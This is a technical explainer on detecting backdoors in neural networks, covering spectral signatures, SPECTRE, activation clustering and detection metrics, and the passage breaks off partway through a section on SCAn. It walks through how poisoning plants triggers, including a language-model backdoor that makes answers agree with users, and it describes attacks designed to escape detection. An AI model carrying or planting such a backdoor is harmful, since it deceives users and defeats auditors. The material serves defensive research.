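# Detecting neural-network backdoors with representation outliers, loss curvature, Fisher information and influence functions

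## What a backdoor is and what an investigator can examine

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that an attacker chose in advance. On all other input the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant one by slipping altered examples into the training data. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel was the first to hide such a Trojan in a network, in 2013. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues made an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a small yellow sticker appeared on it. Language models are also vulnerable, because they train on text from the public web, where anyone can leave a poisoned document, and because people routinely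 download models that strangers have modified.

Three kinds of statistics may expose a backdoor. Outlier tests pick out training examples, words or weight changes that lie far from the rest. Curvature tests measure how sharply a model's error rises after a small change to its weights or its input. Influence functions estimate which training examples contributed to a given output.

### A model that agrees with wrong answers

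In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted a backdoor small enough to study in detail. Khilar fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrow task) SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model, to name capital cities. Many of the questions include a guess from the user, who might ask for the capital of Peru and suggest Quito. The training data give the answer as Lima whatever the user suggests, except in some examples where Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to the user's suggestion. The finished model answers Lima to the question without the phrase and Quito to the same question with it.

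The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the user is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on. Each altered question-and-answer pair is a poisoned example. The poison rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, is 12.5% here, or about 256 of 2,052 examples (171 facts with 12 examples each). Khilar also trained the model on five decoy phrases, including "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which precede honest answers. A detector that only picks out odd prefixes will therefore return a decoy.

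A poisoning rate of 12.5% is high enough to make the investigator's task easier. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, used rates of 1, 5 and 10%. The share can be far smaller in large training sets. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant even for large models.

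Two numbers describe how well the attack worked. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the payload. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered questions with wrong suggestions and found it was close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model answers correctly, and a large drop in it would reveal the attack. In Khilar's test, it was about 0.88 on another 96 questions, the same as without the backdoor.

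Attack success rate means little without the matching rate for untriggered inputs. One of Hughes and colleagues' models, built on Gemma-3-12B, complied with 79% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45% when it was absent, so the 79% alone overstates the backdoor's strength.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write the whole arrangement as a model with two policies. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$,

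$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Actual backdoors are less precise than this and may not have one exact trigger. When the same team cut a trigger into pieces, single tokens from it still set off the payload about half the time in a small Gemma model. Hughes and colleagues trained a model on phrases that stand for Joe Biden and found that phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, at rates of up to 97%. A trigger can be a writing style, a topic, or several fragments scattered over a conversation instead of a fixed string.

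### Loss, gradients and representations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector, the token embedding, then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in SmolLM2. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of learned numbers, called weights, and in a language model it also mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector of activations that a layer computes is called a representation. The vector for "ledger" reflects only that word at the bottom of the stack, but further up it also reflects the preceding "Quartz". The model uses the last representation to compute a probability for every possible next token.

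The loss measures how badly the model did on one example. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token recorded in the training data. Suppose a model without a backdoor gives Lima a probability of 0.9 and Quito 0.01. A clean example, whose recorded answer is Lima, then has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, while a poisoned example, whose recorded answer is Quito, has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

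The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: how much the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, and repeats this over many batches of examples. How hard an example pulls depends on how wrong the model is about it. The model gives each token a score before it turns scores into probabilities, and the slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is that token's probability. That gives −0.1 for the honest example and −0.99 for the poisoned one, so at the start of training the poisoned example pushes its answer's score about ten times as hard. The push fades once the model has learned the backdoor. In one set of Khilar's runs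 the training loss fell to numerically zero and the gradient of the task vanished with it, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to find poison by measuring gradients on a finished model.

### Wrong labels, correct labels and edited weights

Hard examples have a strong effect on a model during training, which explains why most attackers use wrong labels (a label is the answer attached to a training example). If the label for Peru's capital is Quito, nothing about Peru explains that answer, so the trigger is the easiest feature for the model to associate with it.

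Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could avoid using wrong labels, since a person who looks through the data will spot a frog labelled "bird". Simply stamping the trigger on pictures of birds already labelled "bird" fails. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class of image reached an attack success rate above 50%. The model can classify a bird by its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger. In one version, a generative network blended each picture slightly towards another class. In the other, they changed the pixels, within a tight limit, to increase the loss of a separately trained classifier as much as possible. A person still sees a correctly labelled bird, but the trigger now helps the network classify the picture,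 so the network learns to rely on it and the attack works.

The distinction between right and wrong labels is less clear for open-ended text. The backdoor in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) makes a model add a remark about whales to an otherwise ordinary answer. The trigger appears in 20% of the training instructions, and the poisoned answers don't necessarily contain factual errors.

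An attacker with access to the model can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni et al., 2025) describes attacks that change selected weights directly, including one that changes only the embedding of the trigger word. An investigator who searches the original training data will find no trace of such a backdoor.

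An attacker who sets the weights directly can also build backdoors that are provably hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect such a backdoor in certain two-layer networks, even with access to every weight. Khilar points out that these proofs assume an attacker who builds the weights. For backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples, however, Kaneko has argued that if training can install the rule that recognises the trigger, an investigator with the weights can reconstruct that rule. Khilar's own results are consistent with this claim, but experiments on such small models cannot establish it in general.

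### What a detector answers, and what it needs

"Backdoor detection" covers three separate questions:

- Is this model backdoored?
- Which training examples are poisoned?
- What is the trigger?

Knowing the trigger settles whether there is a backdoor, because anyone can test it. Knowing the poisoned examples often reveals the trigger, because an investigator can read them and see what they share. This does not always work. In the Biden backdoor of Hughes and colleagues, the phrase "Joe Biden" never occurs in the training data, and Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on text classifiers whose poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words. Knowing only that a model is backdoored does not identify the examples or the trigger, and failing to find a trigger does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

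A string can produce the payload without being the trigger. One model in *ToxScreen*, built on Qwen3-4B, is meant to mark harmful messages as unsafe, but 97% of randomly chosen tokens flipped its output to safe. The planted trigger ranked first, but the ranking was meaningless because almost any token had the same effect.

What an investigator can find out depends on what they have access to. In the last row of the table, the investigator has both the output and the prompt that produced it.

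| Access | Is the model backdoored? | Which examples are poisoned? | What is the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Indirectly, if poisoned examples turn up | Yes, usually with the help of a model trained on the data | Often, from what the poisoned examples share |
| Weights | Sometimes | Only those that the model happens to reproduce | Sometimes, by search |
| Weights and a clean reference model | More reliably | No better than with the weights alone | Sometimes, from what changed |
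| One triggered output | Yes, if somebody recognises the payload | Yes in principle, given the training data and the weights | Often, by deleting parts of the prompt and running it again |

Training data give an investigator the most information, but they are often missing. A company that downloads a finished model never sees them, and an attacker may have deleted them.

Published results differ on how much an investigator can learn from the weights alone. Using only the model files, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples. The models will often reproduce these examples, including the trigger, when prompted with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and sampled under 510 different settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that of 512 free generations from a model with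 a backdoor about Harry Potter, only one had anything to do with it. The two results are compatible, because the second experiment used one sampling setting and its trigger was a manner of writing about the books, which leaves no fixed string to memorise.

A clean reference model is one that the investigator believes to be free of backdoors, and it shows which values of a statistic are normal. Khilar took two unrelated clean models and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed each model's response to it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78, so most of what looks like a suspicious change is common to every fine-tune of the same base model. Khilar's method therefore needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect any trusted reference, and assume instead that the defender has the weights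 and knows which behaviour to guard against.

Starting from an observed triggered output, an investigator can use influence functions to estimate which training examples contributed to it. Goldblum and colleagues caution that these estimates poorly capture how modern deep networks depend on their training data.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most detectors give each item a score, and the investigator flags whatever scores above a threshold. Turner and colleagues tried a very simple one. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and computed its loss on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of which carried a trigger and a wrong label. Among the 300 images with the highest loss, about 20 were poisoned. In counts:

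| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 49,620 | 49,700 |
| Total | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that the detector flags, 280 of 49,900, or 0.56%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, 20 of 300, or 6.7%.

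The filter had a very low false-positive rate but poor precision because so few of the images were poisoned. If half had been poisoned, the same detection and false-positive rates would have given a precision of 97%. The filter was still of some use, since 300 images picked at random would have contained fewer than one poisoned image on average.

Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

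The same measures apply when the items are whole models, but the counts are much smaller. Khilar's first test for a backdoor flagged 2 of 6 clean models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the 6 and still caught every backdoored model in that run. With only six clean models, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 39% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty.

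## Poisoned examples as outliers: mean shifts and spectral signatures

A classifier can act on a trigger only if the trigger changes its representations, since the final layer receives nothing else. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter for training data on this fact. Their argument has four steps:

1. The network learns the trigger as a strong feature, because nothing else in a poisoned example explains its label.
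2. Within the target class (the label that the trigger is meant to produce), poisoned examples therefore have a different average representation from clean ones.
3. If this shift in the mean is large enough, it causes more of the variation within the class than any natural difference among the clean examples.
4. Projecting the class onto its direction of greatest variation then separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

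Tran and colleagues called the resulting trace a spectral signature and presented it as a property of all known backdoor attacks. Later tests confirmed that ordinary triggers shift the mean, but also showed that natural variation within the class often exceeds the shift. When it does, the projection does not reveal the poisoned examples.

### The original filter

The defender needs the training data and the means to train a network on it. The procedure is short:

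1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Take one class at a time and record the representation $h_i$ of each example at a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average $\hat\mu$ from every representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Compute the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, the direction of length 1 along which the rows vary most.
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((h_i - \hat\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
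6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
7. Once every class is done, train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They chose eight pairs of classes, four by hand and four at random. For each pair, they took 250 or 500 images from one class, marked them with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, and added them to the training set labelled as the other class, the target. They report these amounts as 5% and 10% of the target class's 5,000 clean images, which is about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set.

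With 500 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered test images in nearly every run. In the eight main runs, the filter left between 0 and 7 of those 500 images in the training set. With 250 poisoned images, it left between 0 and 57. After retraining, attack success was within one percentage point of the rate for an unpoisoned network, and clean accuracy stayed at about 92 to 93%.

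In the run with 57 poisoned images left, attack success still fell from 74% to 2%. A filter can miss some poisoned images, as long as too few remain to sustain the backdoor. The number needed depends on the trigger. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports that in undefended networks, 62 images with a single altered pixel produced an attack success rate of 33%, while 62 with a faint striped pattern produced 74%.

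### Does the trigger shift the average representation?

The shift comes from training and is not visible in the images themselves. The same filter failed when Tran and colleagues ran it on raw pixels, even after they turned off the random flips and crops that move the trigger during training. Poisoned and clean images also overlapped on simpler statistics of the representations, such as each vector's length or its projection onto a random direction.

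Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found that poisoned and clean images in the target class formed separate clusters across a range of published attacks. They give two explanations. To label a triggered truck "deer", a network needs a trigger signal strong enough to overpower the image's truck features. The network may also simply learn unrelated rules for deer and for the trigger, in which case it need not represent clean and poisoned images alike. The researchers then designed attacks that suppress the separation by planting triggers on correctly labelled images too.

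When Tran and colleagues added planes labelled as birds to the bird class, the class average moved by 6.2. This movement equals the poisoned share of the class times the distance between the clean and poisoned averages. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in the paper's plots, those averages were about 68 apart. Clean birds have a standard deviation of about 17 along their most variable direction, so the distance was about four standard deviations. For cars labelled as cats, the same calculation gives 5.6 standard deviations.

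Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared ten attacks and found large separations for fixed patches and blended patterns, but small ones for attacks designed to avoid separation. Attacks that keep the correct labels produced small to mixed separations. Separation also depends on the type of network. The rankings of attacks by separation were similar for two convolutional networks (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the ranking for a vision transformer correlated only weakly with one of them, at 0.35. Part of this difference arises because some attacks worked less well on the transformer, and a backdoor that barely works produces little separation.

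*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training images and produces almost no shift between the representations of poisoned and clean images. The paper reports a test of the spectral filter on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter was given the class to examine and could flag 135 images. In most class pairs it found none of the poisoned images, and in one pair it found almost half. A low poison rate cannot explain the failure, since one image in eight was poisoned.

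Results on models that write code are also weak. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applied the filter to poisoned examples with no explicit trigger. The best F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high) was 0.34, which required a poison rate of 20%. This is expected, because without a trigger there is no single strong feature to shift the mean.

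*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested the filter on a code-completion model with 350 million parameters. The scores of clean and poisoned samples overlapped, but discarding the 2% of the training data with the highest scores removed more than half of the poison for all but one attack. That may not stop an attack that needs little poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that succeeded every time at a poison rate of 1%.

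### When the shift dominates the variance

A shift in the mean adds variance along its own direction, by an amount we can calculate exactly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the target class. Let the clean representations have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and the poisoned ones $\mu_p$ and $\Sigma_p$. For a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$. Let $\Delta = \mu_p - \mu_c$ be the shift.

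The mean of the whole class is $\mu = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_c + \varepsilon\mu_p$. The clean mean lies at $-\varepsilon\Delta$ from it, and the poisoned mean at $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$. Each group contributes its own covariance plus the outer product of its mean's distance from $\mu$, in proportion to its size:

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\big(\Sigma_c + \varepsilon^2 \Delta\Delta^\top\big) + \varepsilon\big(\Sigma_p + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top\big).$$

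The two terms in $\Delta\Delta^\top$ have the combined coefficient $\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. If the poisoned examples are spread out in the same way as the clean ones, so that $\Sigma_p = \Sigma_c$, this leaves

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_c + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The extra variance along the shift is therefore $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. It grows with the square of the distance between the groups but, when the poison rate is small, only in proportion to that rate.

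The CIFAR-10 figures fit this formula. For 500 planes labelled as birds, the shift alone should produce a top singular value of about 1,450. Tran and colleagues measured 1,613 with the poison and 1,194 without it. For the cars labelled as cats, the shift alone gives about 1,720, against a measured 1,884 with the poison and 1,017 without. In both cases the shift has become the largest source of variation in the class. (If there had been only 250 poisoned planes, the shift alone would have produced 2,007, more than the measured total, so the assumption of 500 is sound.)

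The theorem in the same paper says how large a shift guarantees success. Suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and that

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Then some threshold on the distance along $v$ misplaces less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples and of the poisoned ones. By the covariance formula, the variance along the top direction $v$ is at least the variance along the shift, so it is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. It is also at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2$. Under the condition above, these two bounds give $(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\|\Delta\|^2$, so $v$ points within about 35 degrees of the shift. The two means are then at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its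 mean. Here it implies that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from its own mean, so a threshold between the two means can separate the groups with the stated error.

This condition is demanding, since the shift must be about 11 standard deviations at a rate of 5% and about 24 at 1%. The successful CIFAR-10 experiments do not meet it. With 500 poisoned images, the theorem requires a shift of about 8 standard deviations, but the measured shifts were about 4 and 5.6. Tran and colleagues describe the constants as somewhat arbitrary. The finite-sample version also requires a number of examples proportional to the dimension of the representation divided by $\varepsilon$, times a logarithmic factor. For 4,096-dimensional representations and a rate of 5%, that is more than 80,000 examples, while a CIFAR-10 class has about 5,000. The theorem therefore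 explains why the filter can work but does not guarantee that it will.

### A harmless direction that hides the poison

Suppose that the clean representations have a variance of 1 along the shift, and that the shift is 5, or five standard deviations, which is close to the real values above. A poison rate of 5% adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 1.19, to the variance along the shift, for a total of 2.19. A rate of 1% adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about 0.25, for a total of 1.25. If every other direction had a variance of 1, the shift would be the direction of greatest variance in both cases.

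Now suppose that the clean images also differ in some harmless way, such as whether the deer stands in grass or snow, with a variance of 4 along that direction. The top direction now separates grass from snow, and the poisoned images are spread along it like all the others. At 5%, with 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,250, the filter removes 375 images, of which about 18 are poisoned on average, no more than in a random sample of the same size. The poison rate would have to reach about 14% before the variance along the direction of the shift exceeded the variance along the harmless direction.

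Hayase and colleagues found that this happens often in real networks. They retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier with some truck images given a one-pixel trigger and labelled as deer. The original filter removed 471 of the poisoned images when there were 500, 103 when there were 250, and none when there were 125. In the last case, the attack success rate rose from 63% before filtering to 83% after. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the rise may be noise, but the filter did not help.

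An attacker can deliberately weaken the signature. Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned images into groups, gave each group a different pixel, and used all the pixels together at test time. Each pixel then shifts the representations of only some of the poisoned images. With two pixels and 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 172, and the trigger still worked 91% of the time on the retrained network.

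Tran and colleagues had anticipated this problem and tested for it. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to increase its natural variation, and added poisoned cars. The filter removed every poisoned car in all eight runs, so a mixed class does not necessarily hide the poison. However, they tested only the higher poisoning rates, 5% and 10%.

### Whitening, and why the covariance must be robust

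The poison in the example is easy to separate along the right direction, where it lies five standard deviations from the clean images. The filter fails because it looks for the direction with the greatest variance, when the useful direction is the one with the greatest variance compared with clean data. Whitening corrects this. It rescales each representation by the clean mean and covariance,

$$\tilde h_i = \Sigma_c^{-1/2}(h_i - \mu_c),$$

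so that clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. Only something absent from the clean data can then make a direction stand out.

| Poison rate | Variance along the shift | Variance along the harmless direction | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, before whitening | 2.19 | 4 | Harmless |
| 1%, before whitening | 1.25 | 4 | Harmless |
| 5%, after whitening | 2.19 | 1 | Shift |
| 1%, after whitening | 1.25 | 1 | Shift |

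If both groups are normally distributed, removing the same 375 images at the 5% rate now catches all but about two of the 250 poisoned ones.

But the defender does not know the clean covariance, because the clean examples have not yet been separated from the poisoned ones. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class removes the extra variance that would reveal the poison. In the example, it would divide the variance of 2.19 along the shift by 2.19, leaving a variance of 1 there as in every other direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes this argument formally. After ordinary whitening, all directions have equal variance, so the "top" direction is random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the poison, so filtering along it does not lower the poisoned share.

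A robust estimate is one that a small number of bad examples cannot move far. Hayase and colleagues compute one with an existing algorithm. It pairs up the examples, subtracts one member of each pair from the other to cancel the mean, and computes the covariance of the differences. It then searches for a quadratic function of the data whose variance is much higher than normally distributed data with that covariance would produce. A large excess must come from a small group of extreme points, so the algorithm removes those points and repeats the process until no such excess remains.

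If the clean data are normally distributed, this estimate is provably close to the true covariance, given enough examples. The number required grows with the square of the ratio of the dimension to the poison rate. For 4,096 dimensions and a poison rate of 5%, this is several billion. Hayase and colleagues therefore first reduce the representations to the $k$ directions of greatest variance, with $k$ at most about 100. Even 20 dimensions would require about 160,000 examples by the same formula, so the evidence that the method works comes from experiments rather than the guarantee.

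### SPECTRE at low poison rates

SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation) combines these steps. It reduces the representations to $k$ dimensions, robustly estimates the clean mean and covariance, whitens the data, scores every example, and removes 1.5 times as many examples as the defender believes are poisoned.

The scoring is also new. Poison does not always lie along one direction. With 500 one-pixel images, the whitened poison varied along many directions, and the top one pointed 36 degrees away from the shift in the mean. Scoring by that direction alone left 118 poisoned images in place. Scoring by the overall length of the whitened vector left only 3, but it does worse when there is little poison, because the one useful direction is diluted by all the others. SPECTRE uses a compromise known as the quantum entropy score. With $\tilde\Sigma$ for the covariance of the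 whitened data, the score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right).$$

Each direction's weight grows with its excess variance. With $\alpha = 4$, the value used throughout, the top direction has a weight of $e^4$, or about 55, a direction with half as much excess has about 7, and one with no excess has 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the squared length of the vector, up to a constant, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the top direction counts. Using $\alpha = 4$, a compromise between these extremes, removed all 500 poisoned images in the case above.

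The results for the one-pixel trigger show how much the method gains as poison becomes scarcer.

| Poisoned images | Attack success without a defence | Removed by the original filter | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after the original filter | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 500 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 249 | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 122 | 83% | 0% |
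| 62 | 33% | 0 | 59 | 52% | 0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 30 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0% |

SPECTRE misses all the poison in the last row, but the backdoor does not work there either. The gap between the methods was even larger with the striped trigger. Of 500 poisoned images, the original filter removed 19 and SPECTRE removed 493. Hayase and colleagues also tried the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image whenever this attack succeeded more than 10% of the time.

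They also tested what each part of the method contributes. With 250 poisoned one-pixel images, the new score removed 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening. With 125 poisoned images and two striped patterns, the robust version removed 124 and the others removed none. Against some label-consistent attacks, however, ordinary whitening did just as well as robust whitening.

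SPECTRE does not work for every pair of classes. With three trigger pixels and 125 poisoned images, it removed none of the deer labelled as cars and only one of the dogs labelled as cats. The dog-to-cat attack still succeeded 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the two groups at an earlier layer than the one they examined.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found similarly uneven results when a defender trains on a small synthetic dataset distilled from a large one. SPECTRE detected the poison in a dataset made from photographs of house numbers but not in one made from CIFAR-10, even when its search was limited to the target class.

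### What the defender must guess

Both methods need an estimate of the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to remove. An underestimate leaves poison in the dataset, while an overestimate removes more clean data but does little other harm. Hayase and colleagues found that once SPECTRE has removed as many examples as are poisoned, removing more catches few additional poisoned ones. SPECTRE also uses the poison rate to estimate the covariance, so a bad estimate can affect the scores as well as the cutoff.

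The filter can be much more precise if the defender knows the target class. The original version runs on all ten classes and removes the same number of images from each. If the defender correctly expects 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 per class, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of those are poisoned, a precision of 6.7%. If the defender filters only the target class, precision can reach 67%. The original filter would also remove 3,750 images from a clean dataset, so it cannot show whether a dataset is poisoned.

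SPECTRE estimates the target class by running on each class in turn and choosing the one where the whitened data have the highest average score. This rule identified the right class in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time, but it always returns a class, even if none is poisoned.

SPECTRE chooses the number of dimensions $k$ in the same way. If $k$ is too small, SPECTRE may lose the useful direction, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate breaks down. One attack required at most 55 dimensions and another at least 85. Fixing $k$ at 20 removed 77% of the poisoned examples on average but none in the worst case. Choosing $k$ automatically removed 98% on average and 87% in the worst case.

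Later comparisons have often supplied some of this information. When Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested SPECTRE against their own method in *SCR*, they gave SPECTRE both the target class and the number of poisoned images, so its score there is better than a real defender could count on.

Their method also looks for a shift in the mean, but it replaces the guesses with trusted data. For each suspect image, it finds the weighted average of trusted representations from the same class that is closest to the image's own representation, and subtracts that average. This removes harmless variation such as grass or snow, if the trusted images include both. The method then estimates the shift shared by the remainders in each class, and examines a class further only if its shift is far larger than is typical of the other classes. It also uses the trusted images to set the threshold for flagging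 an image, so the defender does not need to know the poison rate.

Yang and colleagues report average true-positive rates above 99.5% and false-positive rates below 2% on three image datasets, for attacks that succeed more than 80% of the time. The defender needs about 30 trusted images per class, and the method assumes the attacker has only one target class.

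## Poisoned examples that do not shift the mean: clusters and higher-order statistics

A shift in the average representation is easiest to find when one fixed trigger acts on every input in the same way, comes with a wrong label and appears in a small part of the target class. Four kinds of attack each remove one of these conditions:

- The trigger works only on images from certain source classes (the source class is what a triggered image really shows). Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, give the example of a face recogniser that takes a crooked system administrator for the chief executive but still recognises anyone else who wears the trigger.
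- The trigger differs from input to input, and a pattern made for one picture does nothing on another.
- The poisoned examples carry correct labels, as in the attack of Turner and colleagues.
- The poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones in the target class.

Poisoned examples can outnumber clean ones in a class even when the overall poison rate is low. GTSRB, a dataset of traffic-sign photographs, has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, or about 912 per class. Tang and colleagues added 800 mislabelled images to one class at a time, about 2% of the whole set. Those images make up 47% of an average class, and a majority of any class with fewer than 800 clean images.

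### Activation clustering

The spectral filter removes clean images first when more than half of a class is poisoned. Suppose 60% of the class is poisoned and the shift between the clean and poisoned means has length 1. The clean mean is then 0.6 from the class average, and the poisoned mean is 0.4 from it. The scores are squared distances, so the shift adds 0.36 to a typical clean image's score and 0.16 to a typical poisoned image's score.

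Clustering divides a class into groups without assuming which group is larger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every example, one class at a time.
3. Reduce them to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other.
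4. Split each class in two with k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. Chen and colleagues tried three rules for this, including comparing cluster sizes and using the silhouette score. Clean classes tend to split more evenly than poisoned ones, although some split 70 to 30. The silhouette score measures how much closer examples lie to their own cluster than to the other. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap.

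The third rule, exclusionary reclassification, worked best. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network without it, and uses that network to classify the removed examples. The new network classifies stop signs that carry a sticker and the label "speed limit" as stop signs. The score is the number of removed examples classified as their training label, divided by the number classified as the most common other label. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

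When 10% of each class was poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 59% for clustering raw pixels. The method also made no errors on film reviews, where the poisoned examples were positive reviews that contained the word "travelerthehorse" and were labelled as negative. The smaller cluster's most typical words included "travelerthehorse", "good" and "fun", so a person reading them would have found the backdoor at once.

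If most of a class is poisoned, the size rule and the silhouette rule both flag the smaller cluster, which is the clean one. Reclassification depends less on size, because a network trained without the poisoned stop signs should still classify them as stop signs, however many there were. But if the defender removes the clean cluster, the class has no clean examples left, and the new network may misclassify the removed examples. Both clusters would then look poisoned, and someone would have to inspect them. Chen and colleagues tested poisoning rates only up to 33%, so this reasoning is not backed by experiment.

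Reclassification should also work poorly on correctly labelled poison. A network trained without the poisoned bird images will still classify many of them as birds, so the cluster will pass as clean. With a faint trigger, the method may fail before reclassification because the poisoned and clean examples may not form separate clusters at all. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10 as an example.

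### SCAn and source-specific triggers

An ordinary trigger works almost regardless of the rest of the image. When Tang and colleagues pasted one onto random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. A source-specific trigger has less influence because the network must combine it with features of the source class. With such a trigger, the poisoned images lie among the clean ones in a plot of the two directions of greatest variation.

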